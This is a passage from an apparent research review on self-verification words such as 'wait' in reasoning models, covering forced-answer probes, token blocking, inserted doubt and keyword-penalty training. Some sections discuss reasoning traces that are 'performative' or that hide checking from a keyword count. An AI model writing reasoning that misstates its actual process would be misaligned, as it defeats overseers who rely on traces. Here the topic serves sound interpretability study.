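*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing count of errors. The study tested ten terminal agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. Terminal agents are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the output. Three language models identified the point where each agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was already right before the agent began checking it.

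Verification here means gathering outside evidence, for example by running a program or inspecting a file. If an agent only wrote "this looks correct", that did not count as verification.

| Measure | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent tried to verify | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which it detected an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Solutions that were wrong when it detected an error | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
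| Solutions that were right when it found no error | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Correctly detected errors that it repaired | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

The agents tried to verify nearly every solution, so knowing that they tried barely helps distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The same is true of the presence of "wait" in a long trace. The result of the check is more informative. On average, 31.9% of first solutions were right, compared with 51.5% of those in which the agent found no error and about 7% of those in which it found one.

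The agents' accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, far more than the 1.5 to 3.5 points in *First Try Matters*. The agents had more errors to fix and better evidence to work from. In one example, an agent writes a proof that addition gives the same result in either order. The proof checker rejects it and gives the line number, and the agent repairs that part. A model solving a maths problem without tools can check its work only against its own earlier text.

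A higher detection rate did not mean a better agent. GPT-5.5 detected errors in 49.6% of its wrong solutions, compared with 69.8% for the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5 probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to spot. But it repaired 75.5% of the errors it detected, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired only 23.7%.

### Finding the answer before the model states it

A model may settle on an answer long before it writes one down. Researchers have two main ways of estimating when this happens.

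In forced answering, researchers cut a trace partway through, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and prompt the model to answer immediately. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show which one it is most likely to give at that point, and how likely. The table below illustrates this with invented probabilities for the counting problem from the start of the report, where the right answer is 24.

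| Trace cut after | Forced answer | Probability of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| "so the answer is 28" | 28 | 5% |
| "Wait, [...] I counted them twice" | 24 | 70% |
| "That leaves 28 − 4 = 24" | 24 | 97% |
| "Let me verify that [...]" | 24 | 98% |
| "Alternatively, [...]" | 24 | 98% |

The probability rises most at the sentence that begins with "Wait". It hardly changes at the other two markers, which appear after the model has settled on 24.

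The second method is a probe. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict from them which answer the model will eventually give. The type that works best on long traces is an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. In simplified form,

$$\text{answer probabilities at token } t = \text{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{i \le t} a_i h_i\Big)$$

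where $h_i$ stands for the activations at token $i$, and $a_i$ for the weight the probe gives that token. The matrix $W$ turns the average into a score for each possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on DeepSeek-R1's traces for MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the best probe predicted the model's final choice 88% of the time. A simpler probe that used one token at a time was 32% accurate, not much better than guessing among four options.

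Both methods have weaknesses. Forced answering makes a model commit when it might have gone on deliberating. A probe shows that information about the answer is present in the activations, but not that the model is using it. Both are still useful because the text is an unreliable guide to when a model commits to an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, which covers nine models and seven benchmarks, found that internal commitment and the appearance of the answer in the text matched on only 61.9% of steps.

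### "Wait" before and after the jump

Hwang and colleagues compared right and wrong traces, and also used forced answering to locate each "wait" relative to the point where a model settles on the right answer. They calculated the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its digits. If a model gives 90% to the 2 in 24, and 80% to the 4 once the 2 is in place, the probability of 24 is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

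The probability often jumped instead of rising gradually. The researchers placed the jump at the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A typical rethink is "Wait, but actually", and a typical recall is "Wait, but let me double-check". The labels depend only on position, however, so a "wait" that changed nothing still counts as a rethink if it came before the jump.

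Hwang and colleagues compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B's developers used only about 1,000 traces. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump, but R1-32B's were about four times as likely to be followed by a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the right answer. The researchers suggest that the model with less training learned to write "wait" without learning when to use it.

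This fits the evidence that a model can pick up the word from a few hundred examples. It doesn't show that R1-32B's "waits" helped cause the jumps, and the researchers describe their results as correlational. They looked for the largest rise within 384 tokens of each "wait". If a model writes the word every 200 tokens, at least one "wait" will fall within 384 tokens of the jump even if the two are unrelated. Measuring the rise after ordinary sentences at similar points in the trace would show how much of the pattern comes from this overlap.

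### Markers after the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B. They compared each forced answer with the model's own final answer, whether or not it was right. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

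$$i^* = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so most of the change usually came in one sentence. Gemma often reached its largest rise after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

The researchers then searched the first three words of every sentence for markers such as "wait", "but", "check" and "let's". Markers were about as common after the boundary as before it, and no marker became consistently more or less common across the three models. A reader therefore couldn't tell from a marker alone whether the model might still change its answer.

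Markers could still be linked to the change itself, because each trace has only one boundary sentence and the comparison pools it with many others. If 60% of boundary sentences opened with "wait" and 10% of all other sentences did, the totals before and after the boundary could still be almost identical. Scalena and colleagues could check this by counting markers in the boundary sentences alone.

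Their traces also contain other changes of mind. In many of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the model was confident in a different answer at some point before the boundary. Those traces averaged 688 tokens, versus 306 for traces that went directly to the final answer. The paper compares marker rates only before and after the boundary, so it doesn't show how often a marker accompanied these switches.

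The researchers call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. In one test, they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, and the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they cut the trace at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they altered 50% of the numbers instead, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

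The text before the boundary clearly matters more. But in the test with half the numbers altered, changes made only after the boundary still produced a different answer in 28% of runs. Apparently, a model that has already reached an answer can still change it if the later text contains enough errors.

### Confident and less confident traces

Boppana and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about reflective language. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for "inflection points", which are places in a reasoning trace that show backtracking, a new insight or doubt about earlier reasoning. They gave "Wait" and "Hmm" as examples but told Gemini to include only genuine changes of course, so inflection points are a narrower category than markers.

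They classed a trace as highly confident if the probe gave the model's eventual answer at least 90% probability throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 traces qualified. These contained 2.0 inflections per 100 steps, while the others contained 4.5. For gpt-oss-120b, the highly confident traces contained 5.3 and the others 9.6.

The researchers conclude that inflections are genuine when they appear. They make a stronger claim in the abstract, that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The rates they report imply that about 85% of R1's inflections were in the less confident traces, but so were roughly 70% of all its steps. A trace could also count as less confident without a large shift, for example if the probe stayed at 85% throughout.

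Question difficulty could also explain part of the gap, because the two groups contain different questions. Inflections still appeared in the confident traces, about half as often as in the other group, even though the probe detected no doubt there.

#### Timing within a trace

To test the link more closely, Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, then checked whether an inflection followed within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, passages questioning earlier reasoning were about twice as common in R1's traces after such a shift as in stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond, which requires more reasoning, there was no such difference. For gpt-oss-120b, inflections were more common after a shift on MMLU-Redux and less common on GPQA-Diamond.

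The results also changed when the researchers used a different window or threshold. They found no consistent pattern in timing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's online summary of the paper, they describe inflections as a sign of uncertainty in the response as a whole.

According to *Backtracking is Decorative* (2026), reasoning models decide to change direction before they write "Wait" or "Actually". If so, a search for shifts after the word will often miss them. This would fit R1's results on MMLU-Redux, where inflections tended to follow shifts but shifts were hardly more common after inflections.

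### Do the results conflict?

The main results of *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* and *Reasoning Theater* answer different questions, though the papers seem to disagree about whether reflective language is genuine. One question is how often a marker signals a shift, and the other is how often a shift has a marker. In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 2 or 5, only one of the three markers signals a shift, but the only shift has a marker.

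Boppana and colleagues' figures for gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux show how far apart the two proportions can be. The model questioned its earlier reasoning in 59% of the ten-step stretches that began with a shift and in 35% of those without one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 stretches began with a shift:

| | Stretches | Model questions its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| With a shift | 100 | 59 |
| Without a shift | 900 | 315 |
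| All | 1,000 | 374 |

Most shifts are followed by reflective language, but only 59 of the 374 stretches with reflective language, or 16%, began with a shift. The injected-error test points to the same imbalance if errors are rare. The words will therefore seem meaningful to a researcher who starts from the shifts, even though most of them accompany no change.

The two papers also studied different traces. Scalena and colleagues left out every trace in which the model could give the right answer without reasoning. That rule would exclude many of Boppana and colleagues' highly confident traces, because the probe favoured the final answer from the start. Boppana and colleagues mainly compare whole traces, while Scalena and colleagues compare earlier and later parts of the same trace. An uncertain model could write more markers than a confident one and still spread them evenly before and after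 it settles on an answer.

The gpt-oss-120b results on GPQA-Diamond fit a general link less well, since inflections there were less common after a shift. Wording does seem to contain some information about changes of direction. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found that features of the text could rank a passage with backtracking above one without it up to 80% of the time. Probes did better, so the activations contained information that those features missed.

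## What happens to accuracy when the words are removed or inserted?

Comparing finished traces can't show whether "wait" affects the answer, because an early mistake may cause both the word and the wrong answer. Researchers therefore prevent a model from writing words like "wait", or add them at chosen points, and measure how accuracy changes.

### Blocking a token

Before it writes each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, $z$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

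$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To block a token, researchers replace its score with minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the model can never choose that token, and the probabilities of the other tokens all rise by the same factor.

Suppose a model's next word is "Wait" with a probability of 50%, "So" with 30%, "But" with 15% and "Therefore" with 5%. Blocking "Wait" raises the other three to 60%, 30% and 10%. If the researchers also block "But", "So" rises to 86% and "Therefore" to 14%, so the model draws a conclusion where it would usually have expressed doubt. It can still go back and check a few sentences later, using words that aren't blocked.

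Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, used blocking in a method they call NoWait. They collected frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. Their list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "but", "now", "other" and "any". They then blocked every token that contained a listed word, after removing unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". (They used a large negative score instead of minus infinity, which has nearly the same effect.)

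These are the results on three maths competitions, with the change in trace length in brackets:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

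Traces got shorter in every case, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others. The AIME changes are small. QwQ-32B's two-point loss on AIME 2024, for example, is three fewer correct answers out of 150 (five runs on 30 problems). These three models evidently didn't need the listed words to reach about the same accuracy.

Other models did worse without these words. Wang and colleagues ran two models that reason about images on four visual tests, and accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers attribute these losses to training, because the smaller models learned by distillation (imitating a stronger model's output), while Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. But the distilled models are also smaller, so either training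 or size could explain the losses.

Accuracy held up partly because blocking the words didn't stop models from checking their work. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B with blocking still discards a false root and substitutes its answer into both original equations. Without blocking, it works through essentially the same algebra five times. The main experiments don't include a comparison with blocking other words. Blocking any 17 common words might shorten traces or change accuracy, whatever the words mean.

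### Ordinary words as a control

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) ran that comparison in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They tested two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces, and suppressed markers in two ways. Token suppression is the blocking described above. Prompt suppression is an instruction to use only "formal, objective language" and avoid the listed words, but the model may not follow it.

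The four tests were BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro, AIME 2024 and GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were right:

| Model and test | Nothing suppressed | Prompt suppression | Token suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
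| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

Suppression raised first-answer accuracy in eight of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other eight, although Yu and colleagues write that it improves performance in most settings. The AIME results are the weakest evidence because the test is so small. All the prompt-suppression scores on it are multiples of 1/30, as a single run would produce, although the paper describes averages over five runs.

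For the control, the researchers repeated everything with two other lists. One contained randomly chosen words, such as "near", "total" and "first", and the other contained words about as frequent as the markers. Suppressing markers gave higher accuracy than suppressing either control list in all 32 comparisons. This is how blocking affected the 7B model:

| Test | Nothing blocked | Markers | Random words | Frequency-matched words |
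|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the effects are specific to the markers. The results are impressively consistent, but the control words aren't neutral. A solution to a maths problem often needs "total", "value", "left" or "first", so blocking those words could itself reduce accuracy. The comparison shows that a model can do without the markers more easily than it can do without the control words, which is a weaker finding than that the markers do harm.

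The largest gain in the first table also has little to do with markers. Prompt suppression raised the 1.5B model's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 28.0% to 33.1%. The score was 32.4% when the prompt listed random words instead, so at least 4.4 of the 5.1 points did not require banning markers. The instruction to write formally could explain most of the improvement.

#### "I", "we" and "let"

The marker list is broad. Yu and colleagues chose words that often open reflective sentences, so the list includes "wait", "hmm" and "oops" but also "I", "we", "let", "case", "assume" and "using". They also suppressed lower-case forms, so the model couldn't write "i", the usual symbol for the square root of −1, or use "let" to introduce a variable in the standard way ("let x be the number of apples").

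Any change in accuracy could therefore come from the loss of first-person prose or mathematical phrasing. Blocking "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in one run and the remaining words in another would show which group affects accuracy.

#### A limit of 4,096 tokens

These experiments limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which is short for these models. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* allowed about 16,000 tokens, and the same two models scored 30.0% and 51.5% on AIME 2024 with nothing suppressed, with responses averaging more than 10,000 tokens. With the shorter limit, they scored 15.1% and 21.6%. The 1.5B model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would get about 10% because most questions have ten options. Many of its responses probably contained no usable answer.

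Under such a limit, anything that shortens responses can raise accuracy by letting more of them finish. GSM8K is a useful check on this effect because the limit rarely matters there. Responses to its primary-school problems averaged about 1,000 tokens or fewer in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, and all four suppressed scores were 0.4 to 3.5 points lower than the unsuppressed ones. But the limit doesn't explain every result, since both kinds of suppression also lowered the smaller model's score on AIME 2024, where the limit matters most.

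#### Sixteen attempts instead of one

Much of the paper's case for suppression rests on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16 is about 81%. With prompt suppression, the 1.5B model's pass@16 on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 64.5% to 81.3%, and with blocking, the 7B model's pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 48.1% to 58.8%. Yu and colleagues argue that if models needed the markers to reason, removing them should make correct solutions harder to find as $k$ grows, but correct solutions became easier to find.

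But pass@k can also rise when a model's answers vary more. Suppose one model always gets the same half of a test right, while another has a 50% chance on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but after 16 attempts the first is still at 50% and the second is at almost 100%. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple-choice, and with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Guessing is less likely to explain the gain on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, but that gain comes from 30 problems and was measured under the short token limit.

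#### Checking without the markers

GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each response contained reflection, meaning verification or reconsideration in any wording. Much of the 7B model's reflection remained when the markers were blocked, and on GSM8K almost all of its reflective responses stayed reflective. In one blocked response, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem and replaces 170 with 350.

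Unlike blocking, which removed the words but left the checking, the instruction turned many of the 7B model's reflective responses on GSM8K into unreflective ones. It didn't reliably remove the words, and on MMLU-Pro it sometimes made "wait" more frequent. The 7B model also lost more accuracy on GSM8K with the instruction (3.5 points) than with blocking (1.7). That is what one would expect if the checking matters more than the words, but the instruction changed the whole style of the response, so the difference could have other causes.

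### Training a model to write fewer of them

Training can also reduce expressed doubt, sometimes unintentionally. In self-distillation, a model learns from text it generated itself, often with help such as a worked solution. A model that is given the solution is less likely to write "wait" or "maybe", so the text it produces for training contains less doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026) links losses in reasoning ability after such training to the suppression of expressed uncertainty.

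This is evidence against treating the words as disposable, and it fits the losses that Wang and colleagues found in distilled models. However, text written with the solution at hand probably also contains fewer false starts and examples of recovery, and training on it could make a model worse for that reason too.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* reduces the words on purpose. Besides the rise in reflection words with difficulty, the researchers had found more of them in wrong answers on AIME than in right ones. During reinforcement learning, a program counts 13 keywords in each response, including "wait", "but", "verify" and "hmm", and the reward is

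$$r = C\,\big(1 - \alpha_1 f(\text{keywords}) - \alpha_2 f(\text{length})\big)$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The function $f$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a response has more keywords, or more tokens, than the average right answer to the same problem. The two weights add up to 0.2. The keyword weight $\alpha_1$ is 0.05 for responses with up to 40 keywords, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80.

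Suppose right answers to a problem average 50 keywords, with a standard deviation of 20. A right answer with 90 keywords that is one standard deviation longer than average gets a reward of 1 − 0.15 × 0.88 − 0.05 × 0.73, or about 0.83. A right answer with 30 keywords that is one standard deviation shorter than average gets about 0.95. A wrong answer gets zero even if it is concise, so the penalty only affects how right answers rank against each other.

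The paper describes the method as allowing more reflection on complex problems, but the formula seems to do the opposite, since the weight on keywords triples as the count rises. The method also estimates difficulty from the response's own keyword count, so two answers to the same problem can fall into different difficulty bands.

Across five maths tests, the method shortened the 1.5B model's responses by 53% and raised its average accuracy by 5.8 points. It shortened the 7B model's responses by 35% and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The keyword penalty alone raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 5.6 points, while a length penalty alone raised it by 1.4, which suggests that penalising the words works better than penalising length in general. But the paper compares the results only with the untrained model and other methods for shortening responses, not with the same training under a reward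 for correctness alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 40,000 maths problems would probably have raised accuracy too, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the penalty.

#### When the count becomes the target

A model can lower its keyword count by checking its work less, by checking without signalling it, or by signalling it with unlisted words such as "actually". All three earn the same reward if the answer is right and the length is the same. The reward favours dropping useless checks over useful ones only through their effect on the final answer.

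*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* measures the resulting fall in reflection by counting the same 13 keywords that it penalises. That count is bound to fall if the training worked at all, and it can't distinguish between the three strategies. The paper's one detailed example suggests a mixture of them. On a problem about infinite sums, the original 7B model used 9,713 tokens and 115 keywords, and the trained one used 1,479 tokens and 8 keywords. The trained trace is shorter, and its keyword rate is also roughly half the original's, at 5.4 per 1,000 tokens compared with 11.8. It still includes "Let me just double-check my steps", and both models give the same answer.

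Reinforcement learning can remove "wait" even when nothing penalises it, so a fall in the word's count wouldn't be convincing evidence about how much a model checks its work. An independent measure of checking is needed, such as the injected-error test or human labels from before and after training.

### Adding "wait"

The best-known insertion experiment is in *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Muennighoff and colleagues, January 2025). When the model tried to end its reasoning, the researchers blocked the attempt and appended "Wait" to make it continue. The technique helped give "wait" its reputation for making models think harder. But the model both receives the word and is forced to write more, so an improvement could come from the extra reasoning alone.

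d'Aliberti and Ribeiro added a longer cue. After a model had answered a question, they queried it again with the same settings and the sentences "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On maths, the accuracy of their main model rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over 320,000 pairs of answers. Crosswords improved by only 0.45 points, and the model still solved almost none of the Rush Hour puzzles.

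This is compatible with the researchers' finding that traces with a spontaneous change of plan were less accurate. A model that changes plan on its own may already be going wrong, whereas the researchers applied the cue to every answer, right or wrong.

The paper's counts also make it possible to work out how often the second pass repaired a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one:

| Model, maths | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
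|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because about twice as many of its answers were wrong at first. At those rates, a model that started at about 50% accuracy would gain nothing. Llama lost 4.2 points, so a prompt to reconsider doesn't help every model. The abstract's claim of reliable improvement covers only answers the model was uncertain about, and these figures aren't limited to those answers.

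The researchers tried three other cues, two of which don't contain the word "wait". One begins "Hold on, this reasoning might be wrong" and the other "Actually, this approach doesn't look correct". All three cues were more likely to lead to a right answer when the model had been uncertain in its first pass. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on "wait", but every cue still prompts the model to reconsider. The reported cues don't include a neutral one, like "Here is the answer again", or "Let's think this through step by step" on its own. Step-by-step instructions have long been known to improve answers without any suggestion of an error, so that second half of the cue may account for much of the gain.

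### Adding doubt after a known mistake

The effect of inserted doubt should depend on whether there is a mistake to correct. Theron (2026) tested this in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, using numbers instead of words. Four open models solved maths problems step by step and, after each step, gave a percentage for how confident they were that they were on track. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first mistake in each wrong solution.

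The models hardly registered their own mistakes. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Theron then cut the solutions off just after that step, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. He did the same after correct steps at similar depths. The figures show how often the final answer was right:

| Model | After an error: 95% | After an error: 10% | After correct steps: 95% | After correct steps: 10% |
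|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

This design is cleaner than a second pass with a new instruction because the two versions have the same format and differ only in the number. The gain after an error must therefore come from the expressed doubt. The doubt also lowered accuracy after correct steps in all four models.

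Whether inserted doubt pays off overall therefore depends on how often it follows a real error. If $g$ is the gain after an error and $l$ the loss after correct steps, the share of flagged steps that must be wrong is

$$\pi^* = \frac{l}{g + l}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, that is 3.5 / (6.3 + 3.5), or about 36%. For the other models it is 45% (Phi-4), 56% (Llama) and 67% (Mistral). In the earlier worked example for OLMo-3, where one step in ten was wrong, an error preceded only 24% of the uses of "wait". If inserted doubt had similar effects in that model, adding it wherever "wait" appears would do more harm than good. The models and tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

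In a separate condition, Theron also told the models to re-examine earlier steps whenever the on-track figure fell below 50%. With this instruction and the figure set to 10%, Llama backtracked in 92.3% of continuations after an error and 91.7% after correct steps. The backtracks in those traces were therefore almost useless for locating mistakes, even though they helped correct some of them.

In another condition, Theron inserted "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error", changing the number to match the step that was actually wrong. Qwen2.5-7B then corrected 37.0% of errors, Llama 35.2%, Mistral 13.3% and Phi-4 43.0%, all above the 10% figure. Because the inserted sentence identifies the wrong step, these results don't show what "Wait" alone would do. These were also ordinary instruction-following models, and a reasoning model, which has seen "wait" many thousands of times in training, might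 respond differently.

### Needed, helpful or informative

Blocking the words is the right way to test whether a model needs them. The results for QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B are good evidence that large reasoning models can solve competition maths about as well without the listed words. The results for the smaller Qwen3 models and the image tests rule out the claim that no model needs them. The evidence is too mixed to say whether small models need them under a tight token limit.

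Blocking the words gives much weaker evidence about whether they help when a model is free to write them. If a model replaces "Wait, that's wrong" with "There must be a mistake", accuracy may stay the same because the substitute has the same effect. Inserting the words tests more directly whether they help, but mostly at points the researchers chose. A model writes its own "wait" where something in the trace made the word likely, and the effect there could be better or worse than at the chosen points.

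A better test would cut many traces just before a spontaneous "wait" and continue each one repeatedly, half the time with "Wait," and half the time with a neutral opener. The difference in accuracy would be the word's effect where models actually use it. Separating cases that follow an error from those that don't would also help, since Theron's results suggest that the word raises accuracy in one group and lowers it in the other.

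Neither design tests whether the words indicate checking. Researchers could block "wait" without lowering a model's accuracy, even if the model, when left alone, is more likely to write it after a mistake than after a correct step, as OLMo-3 was. A reader could then still treat the word as a sign of a possible mistake. Conversely, a cue that researchers insert everywhere can raise accuracy without indicating which answers are wrong.
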